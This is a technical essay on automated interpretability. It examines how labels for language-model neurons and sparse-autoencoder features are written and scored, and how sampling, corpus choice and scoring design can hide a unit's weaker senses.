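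Real features can have one description for their inputs and another for their outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business and competition but promotes the idea of war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes another feature that fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "day", "week" and "year", as in "election year". "Units of time" describes what this feature promotes, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second input sense alongside "events".

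Gur-Arieh and colleagues read pairs of labels for 100 autoencoder features to see how often the input and output sides differ. One label in each pair came from the texts that most activate the feature, and the other came from the tokens the feature promotes. All the labels had passed the researchers' tests for both inputs and outputs.

- In 41% of cases the two labels were similar.
- In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the election example.
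- In another 23% the output label was a broader version of the input label.
- In 13% they had no clear relation.

### One test for inputs and one for outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test uses generated text to pass or fail a label. Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers take the feature's highest activation on any token. The label passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five sentences than for the neutral five.

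In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens with the feature held at each of four strengths, which gives 12 texts. The researchers make two more sets by repeating this with two random features, choosing the strengths by KL divergence. GPT-4o mini then picks the set that matches the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

The tests covered thousands of units, with labels from several sources. The table shows the percentage of labels that passed among those written from the top activating texts, those written from the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is held high, and those written from both kinds of evidence plus the tokens closest to the feature's own direction.

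| Units | Top texts: input / output test | Changed tokens: input / output test | All evidence: input / output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B features, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B features, MLP layers | 50.4 / 35.1 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B features, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

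(The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of the model adds to, and MLP layers are the ones that contain the neurons.)

Labels from top texts generally did better on the input test, while labels from changed tokens generally did better on the output test. The gap was clearest for the neurons, where 86% of the labels from top texts passed the input test but only 37% passed the output test, barely more than by guessing. For the Llama features, however, both kinds of label did about equally well on the output test.

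The input pass rates aren't comparable between neurons and features. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a useless label would pass about half the time. A sparse feature may not activate on any of the ten sentences, and then the two averages are equal and the label fails.

Neither test reveals much about whether a label omits a sense. "Baseball", "Python error messages" and the complete label would all pass the input test. "Sport or computing" would also pass about two times in three, because only one of its five sentences has to make the unit fire. A label that omits an effect can likewise pass the output test. If eight of the 12 altered texts are about baseball and four contain Python errors, a judge given the label "baseball" will still pick the right set, since the texts from two random features are unlikely to be about baseball.

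This leniency makes it hard to tell why the combined evidence raised the input pass rate for Gemma's residual-stream features by ten percentage points over top texts alone. The new labels may cover senses that the old ones missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that a longer label gives the generator more chances to include at least one activating token. A list of three guesses would have the same advantage even if two were wrong.

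Output evidence can still help find inputs that a corpus doesn't contain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia's data listed as "dead", meaning that no text had activated them, and built new prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. In the residual stream, 62% of the dead features fired on at least one of these prompts, compared with only 9% in the MLP layers. Most of the successes came from prompts with a single token after the start-of-text marker, and only 12% came from sentences written to fit a label. So a feature's failure to fire on fluent sentences is weak evidence that no other inputs activate it, though firing on a single token doesn't prove that it has another coherent meaning.

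Some labelling tools now collect both kinds of evidence before writing a label. The agent built by Parkhamchuk and Payne can look up the tokens a feature promotes, alter the feature's activation and read the resulting text, and sample texts across the whole range of activations. If it then puts senses and effects into one label, the label may get a lower input score because it includes the effects. Given "events, promoting words for time", a detection scorer might accept any passage that mentions a week or a year, including many that don't activate the feature. Separate fields for inputs and effects would let each score use only the part of the label it can test.

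## How the choice of test examples hides a missing sense

Most of the worked examples so far assumed that the test texts were a fair sample of everything that makes the unit fire. In practice, researchers often favour texts that activate the unit most strongly, or use very few texts, and the same formula can then give the same label a different score. Suppose again that the unit in our running example fires at strength 10 on baseball and at strength 4 on Python errors, and that Python errors are the rarer sense.

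### One label under five test designs

A scorer that makes no errors is given the label "baseball" and must tell texts that activate the neuron from texts that don't. Every test includes 100 texts that don't activate it, and the tests differ only in which 100 activating texts they use.

| How researchers choose the other 100 texts | Python texts among them, on average | Detection score of "baseball" |
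|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest activations | 0 | 1 |
| The 50 strongest, plus 50 random texts from the whole collection | 0.01 | 1 in 99% of tests |
| The 50 strongest, plus 50 random activating texts | 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 random activating texts | 20 | 0.90 |
| Ten from each tenth of the activating texts, ranked by strength | 20 | 0.90 |

(In the second row, nearly all the random texts are silent, so they count as extra negatives.)

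The complete label scores 1 in every row, so a test that uses only the strongest activations can't distinguish it from "baseball". If Python were the stronger sense, the 100 strongest texts would all contain error messages. "Baseball" would then score 0.50, the same as guessing, and "Python error messages" would score 1.

Random sampling and sampling by tenths give the same average, but sampling by tenths varies less from sample to sample. A random sample of 100 activating texts will often contain 16 or 24 Python texts instead of 20. Sampling by tenths always gives 20, because the Python texts fill the two weakest tenths. This advantage disappears if both senses activate the neuron equally strongly.

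Real units can have this pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) plots which tokens activate one dimension of a small model's residual stream at each activation strength. Apostrophes make up a large share of the strongest activations but very little of the middle and lower range. A test on the strongest activations would support the label "apostrophes" and leave out most of what the unit responds to.

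Tests of this kind are common, as *Beyond Top Activations* points out. The blog post *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* uses each feature's five strongest examples to write the label and the next ten to test it. Testing on fresh examples guards against labels that fit only the texts they came from, but it doesn't help with a sense that activates the feature weakly, because both sets come from the top of the activation range.

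### Where the random half comes from

Top-and-random sampling, usually with five excerpts of each kind, is a compromise for units that rarely fire. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to use only random text if the sample were large enough. Their features scored much lower on random excerpts alone than with top-and-random sampling. They expect small random samples to underestimate the true correlation, but labels that describe only the strongest activations would also score lower on random text, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

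For the running unit, a lot depends on where the five random texts come from. If they come from the whole collection, each has a 0.0002 chance of containing a Python error, so the chance that none of them does is

$$(1-0.0002)^5 \approx 0.999.$$

If they come only from texts on which the unit fires, the chance is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33.

For sparse-autoencoder features, researchers have drawn the random texts from those that activate the feature. Cunningham and colleagues used random fragments "with non-zero variation" in the feature's activation, which excludes fragments where the feature is inactive throughout. Paulo and colleagues also describe the standard method as sampling the random half from the "activating corpus". This filter would make little difference for the neurons that OpenAI labelled, because a neuron nearly always has some activation and nearly every text would pass. For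 those neurons, the figure of 0.999 is closer to the truth.

Even when the test includes a Python text, that text may barely affect the simulation score. Suppose each of the ten excerpts has one active token, with strong activations in nine excerpts about baseball and a weak one in an excerpt containing a Python error. A simulator that applies the label "baseball" without mistakes then gets a correlation of 0.99. The strong activations outweigh the weak one, so the score looks excellent whether or not the test includes Python. This is another reason to distrust top-and-random sampling, which failed the sanity tests that Oikarinen and colleagues ran.

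### How many examples it takes to include a sense

If a sense accounts for a share $q$ of a unit's activating texts, a random sample of $n$ of those texts contains none of it with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

| Share of firing | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
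| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

A researcher needs about $3/q$ examples to have a 95% chance of including a sense with share $q$ at least once. That is 60 examples for a share of 5% and 300 for a share of 1%. The formula applies only to random samples. If a researcher takes the strongest activations and the sense activates the neuron only weakly, collecting more examples doesn't help until the sample includes activations that weak.

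The same arithmetic applies to the examples the explainer reads. A random sample of 40 has a 13% chance of omitting a sense with a 5% share. The sample will contain two such texts on average, but the label may still leave the sense out. Paulo and colleagues' prompt includes the instruction "if the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them", and one or two error messages among dozens of baseball reports could easily look uninformative.

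A missing sense matters most when both the explainer's examples and the test omit it. This rarely happens with large, independent random samples. A sense with a 5% share has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being absent from both 40 explainer examples and 100 test examples. But the samples often come from the same narrow source. Atkinson and Feucht describe how OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and used each neuron's top 20 to write the labels. Cunningham and colleagues also took the top 20 of 50,000, gave five of them to the explainer and used another five highly activating fragments in the test. For the running unit, 50,000 passages would include about 40 on baseball and ten with Python errors, so the top 20 would all be about baseball. The second sense would then be missing from both the explainer's examples and the highly activating half of the test.

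Samples can also overlap by accident. Chen found that the Delphi library restarts its random number generator between drawing the two samples, so ten of the 50 test examples for every feature were also shown to the explainer. If the explainer's examples omitted a sense, those ten do too, and only the other 40 can include it. For a sense with a 5% share, the chance that the test examples also omit it rises from 0.08 to 0.13.

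Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer different numbers of examples. The median detection score was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.72 with 20, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. Naming a sense with a share of 5% raises the detection score by at most 0.025, and only for features that have such a sense, so the median could stay the same even if the extra examples improved some labels. These results therefore don't show that 40 examples are enough to find every sense.

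### Accuracy from the strongest to the weakest activations

Paulo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the explainer's examples. They labeled more than 500 features using only top activations, a random sample of activating texts, or equal numbers of texts from different parts of the activation range. For the test, they drew activating texts equally from each tenth, or decile, of the activation distribution, as in their other tests.

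The median scores differed little, but the results by decile showed a clearer pattern. Labels written from top activations were more accurate on non-activating texts than labels written from wider samples. On activating texts, both kinds of label did worst when the activations were weakest, but accuracy fell faster for the labels written from top activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this difference.

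A fall in accuracy at weak activations can have at least three causes:

- The label may omit a weaker sense. In the running example, "baseball" has an accuracy of 1 in the eight strongest deciles and 0 in the two weakest.
- The unit may be noisy. If its weak activations have no common pattern, no label can predict them.
- The scorer may be too weak. The label may cover the weakly activating texts, but they may be borderline cases that the scorer wrongly rejects.

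Comparing the kinds of label helps separate these causes. The features, scorer and test design were the same for every kind, so noise and scorer mistakes probably caused much of the fall that all the labels shared. The extra fall for labels from top activations must come at least partly from the labels themselves. They may have omitted a sense, as the narrow label for the buffer feature did, or described a single sense too narrowly. The average over hundreds of features can't show whether most labels lost a little accuracy or a few missed a whole sense.

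For a single unit, a researcher would learn more from reading the rejected texts than from the accuracy figures. If the texts in the weakest deciles all contain error messages, the label omits a sense. If they have nothing in common, noise is the more likely explanation. An incomplete label can also have steady accuracy across the deciles. If baseball and Python errors activated the unit equally strongly, "baseball" would have an accuracy of about 0.8 in every decile.

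### The same neuron in different corpora

Each sense's share of a unit's activations depends on the corpus (the collection of texts) as well as on the unit. If a corpus contains no program logs, no sample from it, however large, will show that a unit fires on Python errors.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora. They looked at the ten sentences from each corpus that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these three corpora could have written a clear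 label that failed on the other two.

Other neurons showed this too. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

Those patterns are only weak evidence of how many senses a neuron has. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons, and found patterns in 82% of the sets. They propose that the model places similar sentences close together and that each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction would then resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning. Annotators also differed a lot in how readily they found patterns. The experiment does show that a label can depend on the corpus, but it used one activation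 per sentence, whereas the later scoring methods use activations for individual tokens.

Mixing corpora helps, but perhaps less than it seems. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion, partly because its examples come from the Pile, a public collection of many smaller text datasets, and each set of examples covered at least two of them. It adds that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations on only one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues' data suggest that this is a real risk. They compared the ranges of the top ten activations from pairs of corpora and found that the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, the top ten sentences from the two corpora combined would all have come from one corpus.

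The corpus also affects whether a sparse feature fires at all. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in their larger Gemma autoencoder never fired on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text. On the Pile, which is closer to what the autoencoder was trained on, only 1% never fired. Yet the median detection scores were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.76. The median covers only the features that fire, so readers can learn little from it about texts that the corpus lacks.

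Van der Ben and colleagues wrote and scored new labels for the same features on four corpora: the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For the smaller of their two language models, the average detection score varied only between 0.655 and 0.688. But the scores of individual features changed so much that only 15% of the variation came from lasting differences between features. They note that some of this change may be legitimate, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, yet scores were unstable between them too. In simulation, the ten highest-scoring features on the Pile and the ten highest-scoring on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict.

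In this design, changing the corpus changes both the label and the test examples. A unit that fires on baseball in Wikipedia and on error messages in GitHub code could get a different label from each corpus, with each label covering only one sense and still scoring well on the corpus it came from. Testing each label on the other corpus would reveal the missing sense.

### High scores without reading the label

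The way researchers cut and mark the test excerpts can also reveal the answer. Chen measured this with simple rules that use only an excerpt's layout, such as where the marked tokens are, and not the label or the words.

The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random GPT-2 small features. Each activating example was a 17-token excerpt cut around the strongest activation, which fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that did the original scoring were given the labels and averaged 0.838. Using only the number of marks gave 0.969, because non-activating examples had an average of 3.6 marks and activating ones had 1.9.

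The result for the ninth token is less certain than the one for the number of marks, because only the ninth-token result depends on where the marks were. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the positions from the program's code. If the marks in non-activating examples were at random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models.

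Other test sets had other giveaways:

- In newer Neuronpedia runs for 12 Gemma features, the peak could be anywhere in an excerpt of 127 tokens, and the rule based on the middle token scored only 0.552. The number of marks still gave the answer away, with a score of 0.981 against 0.794 for the language models.
- Delphi no longer centres the peak by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating examples. A rule that answers "yes" unless that position has a mark scored 0.978.
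- SAEBench's excerpts have no marks, so these rules have nothing to work with.

A simulator can also raise its score on top-and-random sets just by telling strong excerpts from weak ones. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. In a check that Chen added after seeing the data, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 did not have access to the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule.

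Chen makes this precise by splitting the simulation correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta.$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the excerpts' true and predicted average activations, weighted by length, and $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted token activations after subtracting each excerpt's average. The quantity $\eta$ measures how much of the true variation lies between excerpts, and $\hat\eta$ does the same for the predictions. The first part is higher when the predictions pick out the right tokens within an excerpt, and the second is higher when they pick out the right excerpts. A predictor that gave every token its excerpt's true average would score $\eta$, which was 0.288 on OpenAI's data.

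### Whether scorers use the giveaways

Language models don't necessarily follow a rule just because it can score highly without the label. Chen looked for fuzzing examples where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three scorers. A scorer that followed the rule would have got all 16 wrong, but the three got 14, 14 and 15 right. This suggests that they rarely relied on the middle token, though 16 examples are not many. It is less clear whether scorers relied on the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did well, which could mean that they used the count or that such features are easier to label.

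Chen trained a small network on these excerpts to predict activations from the label and the text, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same network trained without labels still reached 0.438. On ordinary text, with the peak in random positions, the first network's correlation fell to 0.193.

Chen built those ordinary excerpts, called natural windows, for 49 features. Each feature had five 64-token excerpts in which it fired, with the peak at a random position, and five random excerpts. Predicting activity at the best single position for all features now gave a correlation of 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, reached 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models therefore got useful information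 from the labels. Differences between tokens within an excerpt accounted for 0.285 of Jev's 0.331.

Jev's average score was higher on the stored excerpts, at 0.478, but the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The two sets also differed in length and in their share of silent texts, so the giveaway may not explain the whole drop in score. Chen concludes that the stored data inflate scores but have not been shown to put features in the wrong order.

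These giveaways are a danger mainly because they reduce a one-sense label's penalty for what it omits. A scorer that ignores the label and follows a rule gives the same score to "baseball", the complete label and nonsense. If a fuzzing scorer used the ninth-token rule on half of the examples and the label on the rest, "baseball" would score about 0.94 and the complete label about 0.99, so the gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.05. Judging by the 16 conflicting examples, the real effect of that rule is probably smaller.

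Removing the giveaways doesn't make a test sensitive to missing senses. Five activating excerpts per feature, if drawn at random, would still omit a sense with a share of 20% about a third of the time. Shuffling the labels doesn't help either, because "baseball" would easily outscore a label taken from some other unit. Chen also had Jev score 105 alternative labels for the 49 features. When Chen split one test set in half, the best-scoring label differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of the features. Ten excerpts per feature are often too few to show which of two or three labels is better, and the difference between a one-sense label and a complete one may be just as hard to detect.

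## Scoring each sense separately

A single score for "baseball" can't show whether the label leaves out a whole sense or only a few odd passages. Sorting the activating texts by sense and scoring each group separately would show this. But this requires a list of senses, which researchers usually get for real units by having a program group similar texts.

### Recall for each sense

Per-sense recall is the share of a sense's activating texts that fit the label. If the unit fires on $n_k$ texts with sense $k$, and $f_k$ of them fit the label, then

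$$R_k = \frac{f_k}{n_k}, \qquad R = \sum_k w_k R_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The label "baseball" has a recall of 1 on the baseball texts and 0 on the Python errors. The combined figure $R$ depends on the weights $w_k$. In the table, the unit fires at strength 10 on baseball and at strength 4 on Python errors.

| What counts equally | "baseball" | "Python error messages" |
|---|---|---|
| Every activating text | 0.8 | 0.2 |
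| Every sense | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every unit of squared activation | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Texts should count equally if the goal is to predict when the neuron will fire, but there is more reason to count senses equally if the goal is to list everything that activates it, because a label that names one of two senses covers half the list, whichever sense it names.

A serious drawback of weighting senses equally is that the result depends on how finely someone divides them. The label "baseball" has a recall of 0.8 if someone splits baseball into batting, pitching, fielding and trades and leaves Python errors whole, but 0.2 if they leave baseball whole and split Python errors into four kinds. A group of three odd texts would also count as much as the dominant sense. Counting texts equally gives 0.8 however the groups are drawn, because splitting a group also splits its weight. That figure is ordinary recall,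 which doesn't require a list of senses, though the list does show which senses the label misses.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* computes its versions of recall and precision within ranges of activation strength, without sorting by meaning. This would work well for a unit that fires at 10 on baseball and at 4 on Python errors, because each range would contain only one sense. If both senses activated the unit equally strongly, every range would contain both.

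### Scoring a set of labels

A unit with several senses can have a separate label for each. A score for such a set needs at least three parts:

- The precision of each label on its own. One bad label can hide in a combined figure. Suppose 50 silent passages are about cricket, and someone adds "cricket" to the two correct labels. The set as a whole still has a precision of 0.95, although the new label is wrong every time.
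- The recall of the whole set, meaning the share of activating texts that fit at least one label.
- A cost for labels that add nothing. One way to find them is to remove each label in turn and see how far the recall of the set falls.

| Set of labels | Lowest precision | Recall of the set | Smallest fall when one label goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baseball" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "baseball", "Python error messages" | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
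| "baseball" five times | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "baseball", "Python error messages", "cricket" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "baseball", "sport or computing" | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* requires an autoencoder's features to cover all the concepts that matter, with no two features for the same concept. The labels of a single unit need the same two properties.

Removing labels one at a time doesn't catch every kind of padding. A set that replaces "baseball" with "baseball in the first half of the season" and "baseball in the second half" has perfect precision and recall, and removing any label lowers recall. A fixed penalty per label would address this. If each label subtracts 0.05 from recall, "baseball" alone scores 0.75, the complete pair scores 0.90, the set with the split season scores 0.85 and five copies of "baseball" score 0.55. But any penalty also sets a cutoff for how rare a sense can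 be before labeling it lowers the score. With a penalty of 0.05, that cutoff is a share of 5%.

### PRISM: five groups and five labels

PRISM, the method from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, gives every unit five labels. The researchers proceed as follows.

1. They run the language model on excerpts of 512 tokens from web text and work out the unit's average activation on each. They then take 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced levels within the top 1% of activations.
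2. A text encoder turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the excerpts into five groups with similar numbers.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short label for the group.
4. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five labels, after an encoder has turned them into numbers too. Low similarity means that the unit counts as polysemantic.
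5. For the description score, Gemini writes ten texts to fit each label. The researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts, using the AUC and mean activation difference from CoSy.

Sampling at evenly spaced levels is better than taking the strongest excerpts, because a sense needs only to reach the top 1% to have a chance of being included. The method works better for neurons than for units that fire very rarely. The baseball-and-Python unit fires on 0.1% of passages, so it would not fire on about 900 of the 1,000 sampled passages, and most of the five k-means groups would contain text unrelated to the unit.

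The researchers compared PRISM with methods that write one label per unit, using about 60 units from each model. For GPT-2 XL, they used the single labels that Bills and colleagues published, which the paper calls GPT-Explain. For the other models, they used the labels that Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote from combined input and output evidence. The figures are average AUCs.

| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Mean of the five | Single label |
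|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For GPT-2 XL, the large gap between 0.85 and 0.64 is between the best of five attempts and GPT-Explain's single attempt. A control experiment in the same paper shows how much taking the best of five can raise a score. The researchers gave each neuron labels taken at random from other neurons. These labels had a mean AUC of 0.52, about what guessing would give, but the best of five averaged 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's one real label.

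The fair comparison for 0.85 is therefore 0.65. The gain is still large, and PRISM's labels clearly contain information about the neurons. GPT-Explain's 0.64 should be compared with PRISM's mean of 0.65, which is nearly equal. Giving GPT-Explain five attempts per neuron would have been a more direct test. For the autoencoder features, even the best of five labels scored no higher than a single label.

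### Why neither the best nor the mean measures coverage

The best AUC depends on only one label, and the mean treats the five labels as unrelated attempts to explain the neuron. Neither score changes when a sense has no label, as the running example shows.

| Five labels | Best AUC | Mean AUC | Recall of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baseball" five times | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.8 |
| "baseball" four times, "Python error messages" | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 1 |
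| "baseball", "Python error messages", three wrong labels | 0.9995 | 0.70 | 1 |
| "Python error messages", four wrong labels | 0.9995 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

Five copies of a label for the dominant sense get the top score on both measures. Their mean is higher than that of the set in the third row, even though that set names both senses. A method designed to maximise the mean would therefore score best by repeating one reliable label.

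The polysemanticity score would reflect the repetition, since five identical labels have a similarity of 1. But the unit would then be scored as having a single sense, which is wrong if the sampled texts happened to miss the other one. Wrong labels have the opposite effect. Five unrelated mistakes would make the unit appear to have five senses.

This may have happened with Llama. When the researchers compared real labels with randomly assigned ones, the real labels were clearly more alike in most models. For the Llama neurons, they were often nearly as varied as the random ones, and the researchers take this to mean that the neurons' labels are more diverse. But the mean AUC for those neurons was only 0.52, so many of the labels may not describe the neurons, which would also explain the low similarity.

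The description score is also poorly suited to weak senses. The researchers repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with texts from each quarter of the activation range. Labels from the top quarter matched the original result, with a best AUC of 0.85 and a mean of 0.65. Labels from the bottom quarter had a best of 0.69 and a mean of 0.53, hardly better than randomly assigned labels. An AUC near 0.5 can't show whether weak activations have a pattern, because even a perfect label for them will lead Gemini to write texts that activate the neuron weakly, and these won't stand out from the control texts.

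Computing time is another obstacle. Writing the five labels takes about nine minutes per unit on one high-end GPU, so labeling an autoencoder with 131,000 features would take more than two years on that GPU.

### NeuronScope: splitting an explanation into parts

In NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues sort statements about the neuron instead of the texts that activate it.

1. GPT-4o reads strongly activating texts and writes broad explanations that keep every plausible pattern.
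2. It then splits these into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
3. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups sentences with similar meanings. Unlike k-means, it chooses the number of groups itself. The sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes a label.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each label over up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round. A simulator scores every candidate by simulation correlation, and the best one goes forward.

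Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. They picked the neurons that fired most often, so the counts of senses may not hold for typical neurons. The Llama neurons had 4.5 to 5.5 groups on average, and the Gemma and Qwen neurons had 2.2 to 2.5. Rewriting raised the average score in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

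The main comparison is between NeuronScope's labels before and after rewriting. It shows that rewriting helps, but it can't show that several labels are better than one, because both versions have the same number of labels for the same groups. To compare NeuronScope with another method, Liu and colleagues print pairs of descriptions for five neurons but give no scores. Some of the gain from rewriting may also come from selecting the best of up to 40 candidates. If the final scores use the same held-out texts that guided the rewriting, the selected candidate will look somewhat better than it is.

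A label's score also depends on which texts it is tested on. The formula that defines the method's goal scores a label only on the texts belonging to its own sense, but the appendices describe predicting activations on one held-out set for the whole neuron. The appendices' version seems more likely, since the method groups sentences but has no step that assigns texts to senses.

On a shared set, a correct label for one sense loses points for all the firing that belongs to the others. For the running unit, with both senses equally strong, "baseball" would score 0.89 and "Python error messages" 0.45. The average is only 0.67, even though both labels are correct and together cover both senses. More generally, if a unit is either on or off, rarely fires, and has $K$ equally common senses, a perfect label for each sense scores about $1/\sqrt{K}$. That is 0.45 for five senses and 0.65 for 2.4.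 Liu and colleagues' final scores are close to these values, at 0.39 to 0.52 for Llama, with about five groups per neuron, and 0.55 to 0.66 for Gemma and Qwen, with about 2.4. The match may be a coincidence, because poor labels and simulators also lower scores. But since having more senses per neuron would lower scores even with perfect labels, Llama's lower scores are not evidence that its labels are worse.

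Rewriting labels to raise a score on shared texts could also make them stop describing separate senses, because the label for a minor sense gains most by expanding to cover the dominant one. Labels in some of the published examples overlap heavily. One Llama neuron has three labels: the token "Rolla", names of towns known for an institution, and names of any populated place. Rolla is a town in Missouri with a university, so each label includes the one before it. The labels describe one sense at three levels of detail, but they add three to the count of senses.

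A possible sense can also be lost before scoring. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, one of the initial explanations is about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The six final labels cover comment signs, plus signs, and faulty or unfinished code, but none mentions calculation. The clustering step may have discarded that explanation, since HDBSCAN leaves out items that fit no group. The explanation may also have been wrong, in which case it was right to drop it. The scores can't show whether it was wrong, because only the final labels are scored.

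### Discarding duplicates and mixed features

Earlier work on image models had produced multiple labels for a neuron. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which captions the images that most activate a neuron and has GPT-3.5 summarise the captions into five candidate labels. It then generates ten images for each candidate and normally keeps the label whose images activate the neuron best.

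For neurons with several senses, Bai and colleagues keep more than one of the top candidates and drop those that are too similar, using a cut-off of 0.81 on a text similarity measure. This is a simple form of the penalty for duplicates. They illustrate the results with examples and don't measure how much of a neuron's activity the labels cover together. In one example, the extra label adds that the polka dots and metal textures already named are mostly black and white, which is a further property of the same images rather than another sense. All the candidates also come from the strongest activations, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

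Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, exclude mixed features. They train a language model to write a feature's label directly from its decoder direction, the list of numbers that the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations. The training needs reliable labels, so they first checked 200 random features of a Gemma 3 27B autoencoder against their labels on Neuronpedia. For 155 features, the top activating texts were too varied to show a coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label, or 11.5% of all 200 features.

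Some of those 155 features may be noisy rather than have several senses, and others may follow a single pattern that the researchers didn't recognise. Still, if that layer is typical, researchers can't give most features a single-sense label, even using the strongest examples.

Meng and colleagues then had a language model filter the training data. The model rates how consistent a feature's examples are and how specific the label is, and checks whether at least seven of eight examples match the label. It is told to give a low rating to a label that combines different meanings, even when every example fits one of them, so "baseball or Python error messages" would fail. If both senses were equally strong, the label "baseball" would have about an even chance of matching seven of the eight examples. If the baseball sense were stronger, the label would match all eight.

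The filter suits the collection of clean training data, but the test that follows accepts one-sense labels just as readily. A judge compares each new label with the Neuronpedia label and accepts it if either is a subset of the other, so "baseball" would pass against "baseball or Python error messages". The best version of the system agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. These figures cover only features that passed the filter, and even for those features they don't show whether a label is missing a sense.

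The trained model can express two meanings at once. When Meng and colleagues gave it the directions for exhaustion and deadlines together, it wrote "deadlines and exhaustion". But when they gave it the directions for rivers and overflowing, it wrote "river overflow", which a reader would take for one concept. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model expresses both meanings.

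### Units whose senses are known

Nobody knows the true senses of a real unit, which is a difficulty for all these methods. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial units instead. It contains more than 2,000 functions for testing automated interpretability, and 60 of them imitate neurons with two senses. For each of the 60, a language model receives a word and has to answer 1 if the word relates to either of two subjects, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports", and 0 otherwise. The function outputs the probability the model gives to 1. Another 140 functions respond to a single subject.

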